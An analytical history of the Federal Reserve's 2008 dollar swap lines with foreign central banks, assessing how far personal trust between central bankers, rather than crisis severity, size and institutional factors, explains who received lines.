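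Bernanke told the members that the subcommittee already had the power to approve the increase, but that he was bringing it back to them because of its size. Judging by his wording, the three men on the subcommittee had probably approved the $223 billion added from 18 to 26 September without a vote of the full committee, though the Fed's press releases credit the FOMC each time. Bernanke also wanted to extend the lines to 30 April 2009, because a three-month loan to carry a bank past the new year would run beyond the old expiry date.

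The members had few questions. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked what could go wrong for the Fed's balance sheet now that the lines were so large. Dudley answered that the Fed was trying to slow the shrinking of the financial system "so fewer things break". Things were breaking even with all the Fed's programmes running, which he took as a reason to apply more force. Bernanke added that the swaps carried no credit risk because the Fed was dealing with central banks. Evans said he didn't recognise some of the foreign banks that borrowed in the Fed's own auctions, but he supposed that foreign central banks were careful about whom they lent to. He was trusting foreign central banks' supervision in general and mentioned no governor by name.

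All ten voting members approved the resolution, which included $120 billion for the Bank of Japan, although nobody on the call had reported that the bank had replied. Dudley left to prepare the announcement, which went out at 10 a.m.

### Why the caps came off in October

On 13 October the Federal Reserve (2008) removed the caps on its swap lines with the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank. The Bank of Japan was still considering joining them. Fleming and Klagge date the whole change to 13–14 October. The Bank of England (2008) told British banks that there was now "no fixed limit" on the dollars it could supply.

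The four central banks had previously auctioned fixed amounts of dollars. If banks wanted $80 billion and the auction was for $40 billion, half the demand went unmet and the interest rate rose. Under the new system, called full allotment, each central bank set the interest rate in advance and lent every bank as much as it had collateral for. The loans ran for one, four or twelve weeks. According to Sheets and colleagues, the foreign central banks typically paid the Fed one percentage point more than the expected overnight rate. That rate was cheap during the panic but unattractive once private lenders returned.

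The Fed's earlier caps had a technical cause unrelated to trust. Every draw on the swap lines added money to banks' accounts at the Fed, and the Fed had to drain that money to keep control of the overnight rate. At first it did this by reducing its holdings of US government debt. In September 2008 the Treasury began to help by selling special bills and leaving the proceeds at the Fed. Dudley said on the 29 September call that these bills would reach $400 billion that week, and that the Fed couldn't depend on them for long because the Treasury was nearing the legal debt limit.

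In early October Congress let the Fed pay interest on the balances banks hold with it. A bank has little reason to lend to another bank for less than the Fed pays, so the Fed could in principle let the balances grow and still keep the overnight rate up. Sheets and colleagues list the lack of this power among the constraints that had kept the swap lines small. The Fed removed the caps within two weeks of the change in the law. The size of a cap before October 2008 is therefore weak evidence of how much the Fed trusted the other central bank.

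Patricia Mosser, who oversaw foreign exchange operations at the New York Fed, explained in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2019) that the central banks that lent dollars without limit were those with the largest global banks at home. They charged the same interest rate and paid out the dollars on the same day, and the three in Europe closed their bidding at the same time. Canada kept its $30 billion cap despite belonging to the G10, but the cap can't have mattered much, because the Bank of Canada is not among the ten central banks Mosser lists as having used their lines.

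The last lines to open were also capped. The Fed approved New Zealand's request for $15 billion, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand announced in *RBNZ, Federal Reserve announce USD facility* (2008). On 29 October, the Fed opened the lines for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. The subcommittee could approve single draws of up to $5 billion under these lines, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes.

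### How much the central banks drew

The amount outstanding rose from $62 billion in mid-September to more than $330 billion on 12 October, the day before the Fed lifted the caps, and to about $500 billion by the end of October. *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C* (Wiggins and Metrick, 2015) reports a single-day peak of $583 billion, in December, and total lending of about $10 trillion under the programme. The total is so much larger because it counts every renewal as a new loan. A central bank that borrows $1 billion overnight for a hundred nights in a row adds $100 billion to the total, though it never owes more than $1 billion.

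According to Sheets and colleagues, at the peak the ECB owed more than $310 billion, the Bank of Japan more than $125 billion, the Bank of England $50 billion and the Swiss National Bank $16 billion. That leaves about $80 billion for all other central banks. The ECB was well above its September cap of $240 billion, and the Bank of Japan was slightly above its cap of $120 billion. The Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank were well below their old caps, so by December the removal of the caps had mainly allowed the euro area to get more dollars.

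In December 2007, Poole had asked why the ECB needed a swap line when it had dollars of its own. The ECB now owed the Fed over $100 billion more than all the euro area's central banks together held in foreign currency reserves, so those reserves could not have replaced the swap line.

### Eleven weeks and two days

In 2007 the Fed approved a $20 billion line for the ECB eleven weeks after the plan had been worked out. In 2008 it announced $180 billion for five central banks two days after the committee's vote, and three of the five were new to the programme.

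The central bankers involved had hardly changed since 2007. Of the seventeen governors and Reserve Bank presidents on the Federal Reserve's attendance list for 18 September 2007, fifteen still held office a year later. The two who had left were Frederic Mishkin, a governor, and Poole, who had cast the only votes against the first lines. Trichet still ran the ECB, and King still ran the Bank of England. Since the personal ties were much the same in both years, they can't by themselves explain why one agreement took weeks and the other took days.

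The most obvious difference was the severity of the crisis. Just before the 29 September call, the gap between the cost of borrowing dollars for three months and the expected overnight rate was more than two percentage points. In Sheets and colleagues' chart, it stayed below 1.2 points between July 2007 and July 2008. The summer of 2008 is a useful test because the swap contract was already in place, the ECB was drawing on it, and the leaders had been working together on dollar lending since December. European banks were plainly asking for more dollars than they got, but the large increases came only after Lehman failed.

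The Fed also had much less to build in autumn 2008 than a year earlier. Mosser said that conversations about swap lines began informally in August 2007 and became more formal in September, and she attributed part of the delay to tools that nobody had properly tested. Before the crisis, officials had worked on ways to get dollars to foreign banks but had never made any of them ready for use. By September 2008, the Fed and the two European central banks had nine months of draws and repayments behind them, and another central bank could adopt the same arrangement.

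The ECB's insistence on a wider operation probably caused the most delay in 2007. In 2008 the Fed's own auctions were already running, so that obstacle was gone, regardless of what Trichet and Bernanke thought of each other.

Delegated authority seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because committee votes had never taken much time. It spared the Fed two or three meetings of the full committee in September. But the full committee still decided on the largest increase, in less than an hour, and in December 2007 it had approved the ECB's line on the day the ECB asked. The delegation was probably more useful for letting Bernanke promise a foreign governor an answer without first consulting a dozen colleagues.

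The ECB had also changed its attitude. Sheets and colleagues recall that it first presented itself as merely passing on dollars to help the Fed with an American problem, and for that reason insisted on handing over all the interest it earned. They say the two banks still differed in outlook in July 2008, when the ECB raised interest rates out of concern about inflation, in effect treating the financial crisis as over. This is the American account, and the ECB might describe its position differently. If it is even roughly right, a year of frequent contact between Bernanke and Trichet had not brought their institutions to the same view of the crisis, but the events of September did so within days.

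This doesn't rule out that personal ties helped. Trust between central bankers may matter much more on the night after a large bank fails than in a calm month, and we can't learn from two years with the same people in charge how strangers would have managed. The relationships had also had another year to develop. But Shirakawa was new to his post, and the Bank of Japan still got a $60 billion line on the same day that the Fed enlarged the European Central Bank's.

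Personal ties could have helped most in the days before the 29 September call. The Fed had announced a total of $290 billion on the Friday, and by 9 a.m. on Monday eight of its nine partners had agreed to ask for more. Somebody had to reach the right people in Oslo, Sydney and Ottawa, probably over the weekend, and persuade them to take more dollars than some of them expected to need. Already knowing them from Basel would have helped. But the staff of these central banks had also been arranging dollar loans together, since the previous December in the case of the ECB and the Swiss National Bank, and may have known one another well enough from that work.

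## What the central bankers themselves say about personal trust

The FOMC transcripts leave out the telephone calls between governors and the conversations at dinners abroad, where personal trust would have mattered most. Aditi Sahasrabuddhe interviewed people who took part in those conversations, and she makes the fullest case that their relationships mattered. *Central Bankers in Crisis* (2024), her article in International Studies Quarterly, applies the argument to the 2008 lines, and her book *Bankers' Trust* (2025) extends it back to the 1920s. She notes in the acknowledgments that parts of the book first appeared in the article, so the two aren't independent evidence.

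### Why a panic would make acquaintance matter

The argument starts from the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because he can work out the odds, whereas the price of copper in twenty years is uncertain because nobody can calculate the odds. In normal times, a central bank can judge a borrower by its record, its country's finances and its collateral. Sahasrabuddhe argues that a lender can learn much less from those measures in a panic, because nobody can put a plausible value on the underlying assets.

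Officials then rely on what they know of the person asking, such as his competence, temperament and goodwill. She defines trust as accepting exposure to someone when no third party supervises the bargain. The strength of the tie then affects the terms. A stranger has to spend his country's own reserves, pay for bank rescues at home, or borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency and usually sets conditions on their economic policy.

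Fed officials expressed little of that kind of uncertainty about the ECB. *Bankers' Trust* quotes Kohn speaking of "true Knightian uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that nobody can price, on the December 2007 conference call, but he was explaining why financial institutions were protecting themselves. When Fed officials discussed lending to the ECB, they saw almost no credit risk, so they had little need for the reassurance of friendship. The argument that personal trust mattered is more plausible where the borrower's currency was weaker.

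The terms of the swap lines don't follow the closest personal ties very closely either. Sahasrabuddhe counts ten lines without conditions and four with limits, those for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. At least seven other central banks, including India's and Iceland's, asked for lines and didn't get them. She expects the strongest ties among the central bankers of Switzerland and the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy). Yet Australia, Denmark, Norway and New Zealand also got lines without conditions, and their governors belonged to neither the G7 nor the G10. The Fed's view of the risks could explain why the terms differed between rich and emerging countries, even if personal ties played no part.

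Sahasrabuddhe distinguishes trust from things that often accompany it, such as shared training. Economists who trained in the same departments might reach the same conclusion without ever meeting. She doubts that this explains the swap lines, because Bernanke and King, both academic economists, disagreed about how serious the crisis was. Trichet, who had studied Latin and the classics before joining the civil service, agreed with Bernanke on acting quickly. She also argues that King's bank took no line in December 2007 because he thought such support encouraged banks to take excessive risks.

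Shared interest is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sahasrabuddhe argues that it can't explain why central banks keep improvising loans to one another when the IMF exists. William Allen, who reviewed *Bankers' Trust* for the Society of Professional Economists in July 2026, explains this more simply. IMF loans need the approval of a board representing the member countries, and in 2008 the IMF had no facility for lending so much so fast. It lent $18 billion net that year, while the Fed lent $530 billion through swaps. By that reasoning, the Fed would have preferred swaps even if its chairman had never met a foreign central bank governor.

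The Fed may also have relied on the ECB as an institution, whoever ran it. A change of governor would help to show which kind of trust mattered, because only confidence in the institution should carry over to a successor. In *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe argues that ties between institutions make personal trust more likely but don't guarantee it. She also says that nobody can measure personal trust, so she looks for traces of it, including private approaches between leaders, agreements they reach before their committees meet, personal reasons in official discussions, and refusals to countries that qualified on paper.

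Central bankers would probably have approached each other privately and reached early agreements even if personal trust had played no part, because news of a swap moves markets and somebody has to make the first call. Accounts that give personal reasons for a decision or describe a puzzling refusal are better evidence that trust mattered, and they come mostly from the emerging economies.

### Whom she interviewed

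In *This Time It's Personal*, the working paper on the same interviews, Sahasrabuddhe (2022) says she emailed former heads and deputies of major central banks, then found more people through those she had met. She conducted 20 interviews with central bankers in the United States, Britain, Japan, Europe and India. Nearly all took place between autumn 2018 and summer 2020, although Kohn spoke to her by telephone in May 2018. The book has 29 interviewees. Eight are named: Bernanke, Kohn, King, Tucker, Trichet, Shirakawa, Charlie Bean of the Bank of England and Duvvuri Subbarao of the Reserve Bank of India. The other 21 asked her not to identify them.

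The interviews were semi-structured, so the researcher had a set of topics but let the conversation wander. She first asked each person to recount the crisis, and later asked directly about relationships with foreign counterparts and whether they had affected what central banks did. Before she reached those questions, one former Fed official told her how important it was to be able to get your counterpart on the phone. That is stronger evidence than a reply to a direct question would be, though the official evidently knew what she was studying.

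Sahasrabuddhe acknowledges the limits of the sample. Several people in the United States, Mexico, Iceland and elsewhere declined or never replied, and most of those interviewed came from places that had received swap lines. Finding people by referral probably skewed the sample further, because central bankers are likely to suggest colleagues they get on with. None of the eight named interviewees ran the central bank of a country like Norway or New Zealand, which got a line from outside the inner circle. An interview with a governor who barely knew Bernanke but still received a $15 billion line would have been valuable.

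### What contact is supposed to have achieved

Trichet told Sahasrabuddhe that the leading central bankers had formed a "collective brain". He said their ties were personal as well as professional, and that their "extraordinary confidence and intimate knowledge" of one another helped them find common solutions. They had entered the crisis with different views of it, so he can't have meant that they simply thought alike. But it is unclear from the phrase what this group could do that well-briefed strangers could not, and other witnesses are more specific.

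Bean said that arrangements like the swap lines do get done eventually, but that in uncertain conditions it is difficult to start them quickly without personal relationships. On his account, which is plausible, friendship might have saved days or weeks, but the swap lines would probably have come without it.

In his memoir, *Tumultuous Times*, which *Bankers' Trust* quotes, Shirakawa writes that in September 2008 the Bank of Japan's line was "up and running in a matter of a few days", after an extraordinary meeting in the middle of the night. He attributes the speed to "strong mutual trust among central banks", which sounds more like trust in institutions than in people. In his interview, however, he said that when decisions had to be quick, trust between institutions depended on trust between their leaders. But the Fed already had a swap contract ready, so personal ties don't fully explain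 the speed.

The best story is of a frank conversation between Tucker and Kohn, who had become friendly largely through meetings in Basel. On a visit to South Africa, they walked together to a formal dinner. Tucker recalled that they talked for a long time and that he sensed the Fed wanted to act jointly with others. They discussed how central banks could show the world some "joinedupness" while each adapted its measures to its own circumstances. Official discussions followed among the Fed, the Bank of England and others, and the central banks made a joint announcement a few weeks later. The Financial Times's front-page headline was about the coordination. Kohn told Sahasrabuddhe that his close working relationship with Tucker had been very useful when their financial systems were under stress.

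The two men discussed something very close to the joint announcement of 12 December 2007, in which the Bank of England offered sterling and took no dollars. Their walk therefore seems to have helped produce that announcement, but not a British swap line. The walk may have indirectly helped the ECB's line, since the ECB wanted a wider operation. Kohn could also argue more confidently for joint action on 6 December if he already knew the British were interested.

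A walk also let each man find out what the other would accept without making a formal request that the other might have to refuse. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister at the peace conference after the First World War, valued social meetings for the same reason. *Bankers' Trust* quotes him explaining that one can raise a point over a meal, pursue it if it goes well and drop it if it doesn't.

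Several central bankers told Sahasrabuddhe that the Basel dinners also let governors talk openly about markets and disagree without investors hearing of it. Subbarao, who became governor in September 2008, saw the dinners as an outsider. He told her that a handful of leaders, usually from the G7, had often agreed on the key decisions before a wider meeting and presented them to everyone else as settled. Subbarao had no reason to flatter the group, so his account makes Trichet's description of its closeness more credible.

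Secrecy mattered for swaps because a rumour that a country's banks needed dollars could have made lenders pull back further. Shirakawa stressed that nothing about Japan's line leaked beforehand. Bernanke also kept discussions inside the Fed to a small group. American law required the Board of Governors to open its meetings to the public, with some exceptions, when four or more governors met. Bernanke therefore tried out ideas with Kohn, Warsh and Geithner, who was not a Board member and so didn't count toward the four. Knowing that a foreign colleague was discreet must have made it easier to confide in him. Still, central bankers who hardly know each other routinely keep market secrets, because their jobs depend on it.

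The central bankers are vaguer about whether friends were more likely to keep their promises, although this is central to Sahasrabuddhe's theory. King told her that "if you trust your counterpart", you can "give the Fed a call" in an emergency. He had been close to Roger Ferguson, Kohn's predecessor as vice chairman, and had arranged a swap line with him in September 2001. Some central bankers said that in the earliest days leaders agreed on huge sums overnight, on their word alone.

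This can't be literally true of the first swap lines, because the FOMC voted before any money moved. A leader's word was more likely to matter between the phone call and the vote. Bernanke had to believe that Trichet could get the ECB to agree, and Trichet had to believe that Bernanke could get the FOMC to agree. According to ECB officials, both men worked to build support at home so that they would not have to go back on their word.

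Allen writes in his review that the financial risk in a swap has little to do with the officials' personalities. He says that knowing the other person reduces the risks of negotiating, which diplomats of all kinds face: the other person may hide his real motive, lack the authority to deliver what he proposes, or fail to understand the problem. Allen gives trust a smaller role than Sahasrabuddhe does, and his view fits the transcripts better, because the Fed's officials worried far more about how a swap would look and whether the ECB would take it than about whether the ECB would repay.

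### Do the decisions follow the Basel meetings?

The governors met every two months, and their 2007 meetings match the dates of the swap decisions fairly well. Tucker and Kohn very likely took their walk during the November meeting in Cape Town, a few weeks before the joint announcement. If the meetings kept to their usual schedule, the governors had also gathered around September, when Bernanke and Trichet were working out their plan for joint auctions.

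That is weaker evidence than it looks. When meetings are two months apart, any date in the year is within about a month of one, so a decision "a few weeks" after a meeting is unremarkable. Bernanke didn't say where he and Trichet had talked, and they could have talked only by telephone.

In autumn 2008 the timing of the swap lines no longer matches that of the Basel meetings. The Fed added or enlarged lines at least six times between 18 September and 29 October, and a two-month schedule leaves room for at most one meeting in those six weeks, so the central bankers can't have made these decisions at the meetings. Shirakawa recalls conference calls at odd hours, sometimes without having slept. The Basel meetings could have helped only by letting the central bankers get to know one another beforehand.

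Many of the friendships in Sahasrabuddhe's account began outside the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Bernanke and King met at MIT, and King and Trichet at Cambridge. Bernanke first met Trichet in New York, during an IMF meeting. Bernanke told Sahasrabuddhe that building good relations with foreign policymakers was an early priority for him as chairman, and he had a reunion lunch with King soon after taking office. Tucker and Kohn are the clearest case of a friendship that began in Basel. For the others, BIS meetings probably helped more to maintain acquaintances than to start them.

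### Other recollections, and the reviewers

Some of the recollections are about Bernanke himself more than his friendships. In a 2010 oral history interview for the Fed, the interviewers asked Kohn how Paul Volcker, the chairman in the early 1980s, might have handled such a crisis. He answered that Volcker would have been more sceptical of financial innovation. Several of Sahasrabuddhe's interviewees raised a similar hypothetical, some imagining Sheila Bair in Bernanke's place. Bair ran the agency that insures American bank deposits and worried that rescues would encourage recklessness. If these witnesses are right, it mattered a great deal who chaired the Fed. That would not show that the chairman's friendships mattered, because someone with Bernanke's views might have opened the swap lines without having friends abroad, and someone with Bair's views might have refused despite a close friendship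 with Trichet.

Officials who worked on the details, such as Patricia Mosser and Nathan Sheets, talk less about personal ties and more about untested tools and limits on the Fed's balance sheet. Their accounts don't contradict the governors'. People tend to remember the part they saw, and a governor on the telephone saw little of the work on contracts and auctions that made his promise possible. Some of the leaders' first conversations also took place without their own staff's knowledge, so we can't conclude much when a staff member doesn't mention them.

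The published reviews disagree about how far to take the argument. Central Banking's *Book notes* calls *Bankers' Trust* a "novel investigation". The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, reviewing it for Foreign Affairs in January 2026, summarises its argument as saying that central bankers' shared backgrounds and personal connections significantly influence cooperation, beyond geopolitics and national interest. He groups shared background with personal connection, whereas Sahasrabuddhe tries to separate them. The two are easy to group together because the same careers tend to produce both.

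Allen is the most critical. He praises Bernanke's foresight and courage in expanding the swap lines and agrees that personalities can shape policy. But he thinks Sahasrabuddhe consistently gives relationships too much influence and "the march of events" too little. Some of the disagreement depends on the version of her claim. In the book's introduction, she treats trust as one explanation among several. In a short essay about *Bankers' Trust* that she wrote for the website Rorotoko in December 2025, she says that who gets help depends less on treaties or rules than on whether the individuals trust each other. The interviews support the introduction's claim better than the essay's.

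### Did they have reason to exaggerate?

Most of these central bankers were recalling events from ten or more years earlier. By then they knew that the swap lines had worked and that the Fed had been repaid, which may have led them to remember the negotiations as friendlier than they were. Governors may also prefer accounts in which their own judgment and character mattered a lot.

Sahasrabuddhe replies that the central bankers had reason to play down their influence. After the crisis, politicians and the public attacked central banks as secretive and undemocratic, so an official gained little by admitting that he and a few friends had gone around the usual procedures. Most of those she interviewed had also left office and could speak more freely. She asked people on opposite sides of a negotiation about the same events, compared their accounts with transcripts, press reports and congressional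 hearings, and found no significant discrepancies.

These checks are useful but limited. With permission, Sahasrabuddhe told later interviewees what earlier ones had said. This helps catch false claims but can also lead people toward the same story. The transcripts can't show what leaders said on the telephone. Historians can read the long letters central bankers wrote each other in the 1920s, but Sahasrabuddhe had no private correspondence from 2007 and 2008 to compare with the interviews. The clearest written trace of a personal request is from May 2010, after the original lines had expired.

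Her point about understatement applies to some statements more than others. A retired governor can safely say that he trusted his colleagues, and it makes him look good. Saying that the Fed refused a country because nobody at the Fed knew its governor well would be much more damaging. Sahasrabuddhe did hear remarks of that kind, but mostly from people who did not want to be named.

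## Mexico, India and Iceland: who was helped and who was refused

In late October 2008 the Fed had swap lines with nine central banks, all in rich economies, and then had to decide whether to offer them to emerging economies. Its ties to central bankers there varied much more than its ties to those in rich economies. Some of the governors who wanted lines had friends at the Fed, while others had hardly met anyone there. Several European central bankers also distrusted the governor of Iceland's central bank. Because the Fed helped some of these countries and refused others, comparing them is a better test of whether personal ties decided access than looking at the rich countries alone.

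At its meeting on 28 October, the FOMC treated New Zealand differently from Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. Bernanke asked whether anyone had a comment on a $15 billion swap line for New Zealand. Nobody did, and the members approved it. The discussion of the other four countries fills more than thirty pages of the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008).

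### The staff's case for the four

Nathan Sheets recommended lines of $30 billion each for Mexico, Brazil, Korea and Singapore, the same limit that Canada, Sweden and Australia had. He argued that serious trouble in any of the four could spread to the United States, because Mexico, Brazil and Korea each produced about $1 trillion a year and Singapore was a major financial centre. He also argued that they had run prudent policies and were suffering mainly from a panic that had begun in rich countries. Finally, he thought the lines would help, because dollars were already scarce in Brazil and Korea, and the Mexican and Singaporean authorities wanted protection in case the same happened to them around the new year.

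All four held large dollar reserves, and Sheets thought they could cope without the Fed in most circumstances. Gary Stern asked what reserves were for if countries didn't use them at a time like this. Kohn replied that they were already using them to some extent, and that selling more could hurt Americans, because the countries held bonds issued by American mortgage agencies and large, sudden sales would worsen the trouble in the US mortgage market. Geithner said the Fed might feel more comfortable lending to these countries than to the Europeans, who had let their banks build up huge dollar debts with no plan for supplying dollars in a crisis.

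The obvious alternative was the International Monetary Fund. Sheets said it could lend about $250 billion in total, and the four lines, at $120 billion, would equal almost half of that. The four governments also didn't want to go to the IMF, because they no longer thought of themselves as countries that needed it. The IMF was about to approve a new loan facility, with few conditions, for a wider range of countries. Bernanke had spoken that morning to the IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, and they had agreed to announce the two measures together the next day.

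Bernanke had also consulted the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. Both departments thought these were the right four countries and that the Fed probably shouldn't add more, for diplomatic as well as economic reasons. It isn't clear whether the departments helped draw up the list or only endorsed it. Either way, diplomacy played a part in this decision, unlike in the FOMC's debates on the ECB's line.

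### Safeguards and objections

Charles Evans asked how the Fed could lose money on the lines. Sheets said it would do so only if three unlikely things happened together: the local borrowers defaulted, their central bank refused to repay the Fed, and its currency fell a long way.

The staff had still added protections. The Foreign Currency Subcommittee would have to approve each draw, and no draw could exceed $5 billion. The borrowing central bank would have to announce that it had drawn on the line and how it had distributed the dollars. If it didn't repay, the New York Fed could take other assets that the country kept there. Eric Rosengren pointed out that a central bank planning to default would withdraw those assets first. Sheets conceded this but said the bank would have to act quickly, because no draw would last longer than three months.

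The Fed also gave these countries less freedom in using the money. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed noted that the Swiss National Bank planned to draw on its line to help buy up to $60 billion of assets from a single large bank, and asked whether Brazil could do the same. Sheets said no. He expected the four to lend the dollars openly, through something like an auction, and to tell the Fed beforehand how they would do it.

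Jeffrey Lacker asked why the Fed should accept pesos or won as security when it could lend against the US government bonds these countries owned. The ECB had just made a similar arrangement with Hungary, lending euros against euro securities. Kohn thought asking for such collateral would suggest that the Fed doubted the four central banks' promises. Richard Fisher said it would insult them, especially Mexico, which he saw no reason to treat differently from Canada. Bernanke objected that new terms would mean restarting the negotiations, and he wanted to make the announcement the next day.

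When Fisher spoke of an insult to the four countries, he was talking about the collateral. *Bankers' Trust* reports instead that he thought it would be an insult not to give them swap lines, and uses the remark as evidence of personal loyalty. But he said it of all four, including Brazil, which he had called "the dodgiest of the lot" a few minutes earlier, so he can't have been expressing trust in a particular friend.

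Rosengren wanted to go further and let any country outside the four borrow if it pledged enough US government bonds. Under that rule, the Fed would not have had to choose between applicants, and a governor's friendships could have had little effect on his chances. The committee didn't adopt it, so the Fed still chose countries by judgment, which left some room for personal ties to influence the choice.

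Charles Plosser had the most objections. He didn't like the Fed consulting the State Department about which countries could borrow, and he couldn't see where the lending would stop. If the Fed helped four countries, investors might grow suspicious of those just below them, or those countries might band together and demand the same treatment. He would have preferred even the four to use their own reserves and the IMF. He told Sheets that he was using the same criteria as the staff but leaned the other way on each marginal question.

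Plosser and Stern nevertheless voted in favour, reluctantly, and the decision was unanimous. Several members insisted that the full committee decide on any further emerging economy, although Geithner and Randall Kroszner, one of the governors, would have left this to the subcommittee. Bernanke agreed to consult the full committee. In September it had allowed Bernanke, Geithner and Kohn to open new lines by themselves. Now a governor in an emerging economy who was friendly with one of the three would also need the approval of committee members he had never met.

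### The applicants who got nothing

Fisher asked whether other countries had approached the Fed. Sheets said they had, and that the staff had done everything they could to discourage it. He later said they had already said no to some. The Fed blacked out most of the names before publishing the transcript. It seems that the staff turned away at least some applicants without a committee vote, so we can learn much more from the debate about why the Fed chose the four than about why it refused the others.

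Outside researchers have therefore had to compile the list of refusals themselves. *Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe 2019) lists Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey, relying on a 2014 book by the economist Eswar Prasad. *Bankers' Trust* lists the same seven, but Sahasrabuddhe's 2022 working paper adds Hungary and Russia, so the total remains uncertain. Hungary would have been easy for the Fed's staff to refuse, because Sheets wanted Europe's emerging economies to ask the ECB.

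If personal ties decided access, the countries that got swap lines should be those whose governors had friends at the Fed. The table compares seven countries. Information on the size and need of the first four comes from the October debate, and *Bankers' Trust* counts the other three among the fifteen economies with the largest dollar shortages.

| Country | Size | Dollar shortage in late 2008 | Known relations with Fed officials | Line |
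|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | about $1 trillion | feared, not yet present | several officials knew the governor well | $30 billion |
| Brazil | about $1 trillion | growing quickly | governor had worked in American finance | $30 billion |
| South Korea | about $1 trillion | growing quickly | none described | $30 billion |
| Singapore | smaller, but a financial centre | mild | none described | $30 billion |
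| India | over $1 trillion | among the fifteen largest | governor new and little known | none |
| Chile | small | among the fifteen largest | none described | none |
| Iceland | about $20 billion | among the fifteen largest | governor distrusted | none |

The size of a country's economy predicts whether it received a swap line in every case except India, which was refused despite its large economy, and Singapore, a small economy whose banking sector strengthened its case. Known friendships among central bankers are consistent with the decision to help Mexico, and perhaps Brazil, but don't explain the lines given to Korea and Singapore.

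Chile shows how much size mattered. Fisher said it was the only other country he might ever consider, although it was tiny, and other members repeatedly cited it as an example, but the Fed didn't give it a swap line. Indonesian policymakers had some personal access to Fed officials. One former policymaker told Sahasrabuddhe that he and his colleagues had raised the idea of a line with Geithner and Bernanke at international meetings, and that Geithner brusquely told them to get their house in order first. The policymaker resented Geithner's manner but wasn't entirely surprised by the answer, since Indonesia was less important to the world economy than the countries that got lines.

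### Mexico: a friend who didn't need the money

Mexico is a good case for the influence of personal ties because it had little immediate need for a swap line. Its governor, Guillermo Ortiz, told Sheets that Mexican institutions were lending more dollars to the United States than they were borrowing. Some Mexican companies had lost money on complicated financial bets, but the Bank of Mexico was meeting their need for dollars from its reserves.

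Mexico already had a standing line of $3 billion with the Fed under the North American Framework Agreement, a companion to the NAFTA trade treaty. Plosser asked why the Fed couldn't use that one. Sheets answered that in principle the committee could raise its limit, but the new contract had better safeguards and suited the present crisis. Foreigners owned almost all of Mexico's large banks, and Plosser suggested that the Spanish-owned ones could get dollars through the ECB. William Dudley replied that a bank's collateral was often in the wrong country.

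Ortiz had unusually good connections at the Fed. Sheets had worked closely with the Bank of Mexico, and colleagues told Sahasrabuddhe that Sheets and Ortiz had become close personally as well as professionally. Bernanke made a point of getting to know Ortiz at an IMF meeting soon after becoming chairman. When Sahasrabuddhe asked why some people at the Fed had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of borrowing from the IMF, a former FOMC official replied, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties." A former New York Fed official who had worked on the emerging-market lines said there was no substitute for interpersonal trust in a crisis.

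This last remark is more persuasive than a governor's praise for his colleagues, because it comes from the lender's side and makes the Fed look bad. But it may have been partly a joke. Even taken literally, it explains why officials were considerate towards Mexico but doesn't show whether they would have refused a Mexican governor they didn't know.

The transcript shows one way the relationship may have helped. Fisher, who had called Ortiz a very good governor, asked what argument Ortiz had made for the swap line. Sheets reported Ortiz's assurance that Mexico would use its own reserves as its first, second and third lines of defence. Kohn added more details of what Ortiz had said, and nobody questioned the promise. It could reassure a committee worried about lending $30 billion to a country with no urgent need, but only if the members believed Ortiz meant it.

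On the other hand, Ortiz was the only foreign central bank governor anyone named in the debate. Brazil, Korea and Singapore got equally large lines, though nobody mentioned their governors. If the committee had needed to trust a particular governor before lending, somebody would probably have asked about those three.

Mexico's location and size would very likely have put it on the list even without personal ties. Sheets said its economy was especially closely tied to that of the United States, and Fisher, who had negotiated trade with all four countries for four years, spoke of national security. The existing line also meant that the Fed had accepted Mexico as a borrower long before Bernanke met Ortiz. Friendship did not get Mexico better terms than the other three countries, either. Fisher thought it deserved the same treatment as Canada, but it got the same $5 billion limit on draws as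 Brazil. Ortiz's reputation probably made a precautionary line easier to approve, without being the reason Mexico qualified.

### Korea and Brazil: similar help with weaker ties

No one in the October debate described a friendship between Fed officials and the head of the Bank of Korea, and *Bankers' Trust* doesn't describe one either. Fisher argued for Korea on the grounds that it was a successful economy that people overlooked, and that the United States had been trying for some time to reach a free trade agreement with it. The Korean government, like the other three, had told the Fed that a line could do a lot for confidence. Korean officials clearly wanted the line, but that doesn't show they had friends at the Fed.

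Korea also needed the dollars. The Bank of Korea had drawn $13.35 billion of its $30 billion swap line by early 2009, according to a news report reproduced in Mosler Economics' *Fed balance sheet*. Its reserves had fallen for eight straight months in 2008 before rising slightly in December. At $201 billion, they were still the sixth largest in the world. Some economists, including Maurice Obstfeld, argued that the Fed's line had mattered to countries like Korea only as a signal. Varma, a professor who blogs about financial markets, countered that Korea's reserves looked ample only if one ignored the dollars its banks and companies owed. The size of Korea's draws at least partly supports him, because a country that wanted only a signal would have had no reason to borrow.

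China and Japan also enlarged their swap lines with Korea to $30 billion each in December 2008. Korea could therefore get similar help from three central banks, so a special relationship with the Fed is not needed to explain the Fed's help.

Brazil offers a little more evidence of personal ties. Henrique Meirelles, who ran its central bank, had spent much of his career in American finance. A former head of the bank told Sahasrabuddhe that those connections must have helped, but he or she had no part in the negotiations and was guessing. A former Fed staff member who had helped run the lines called Brazil corrupt and closed and said, "I don't know why they got a swap".

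Fisher's reason was Brazil's size. Brazil might be dodgy, but by his figures it produced 40% of the output of Latin America south of the Yucatán and had about 60% of the people. Sheets also told the committee that Brazil's dollar shortage was getting worse. Brazil's size and its dollar shortage seem a better explanation than Meirelles's contacts, which evidently hadn't persuaded everyone at the Fed that Brazil was trustworthy.

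### India: the next in line

Sheets admitted that wherever the Fed drew the line, some country would be just outside it. He thought India had the next strongest case, but he supported leaving it out because its financial system was less developed than those of the four chosen countries and less integrated into world finance. He was comfortable with the choice because he saw a wider gap between the four and India than at any other point where the Fed might have drawn the line.

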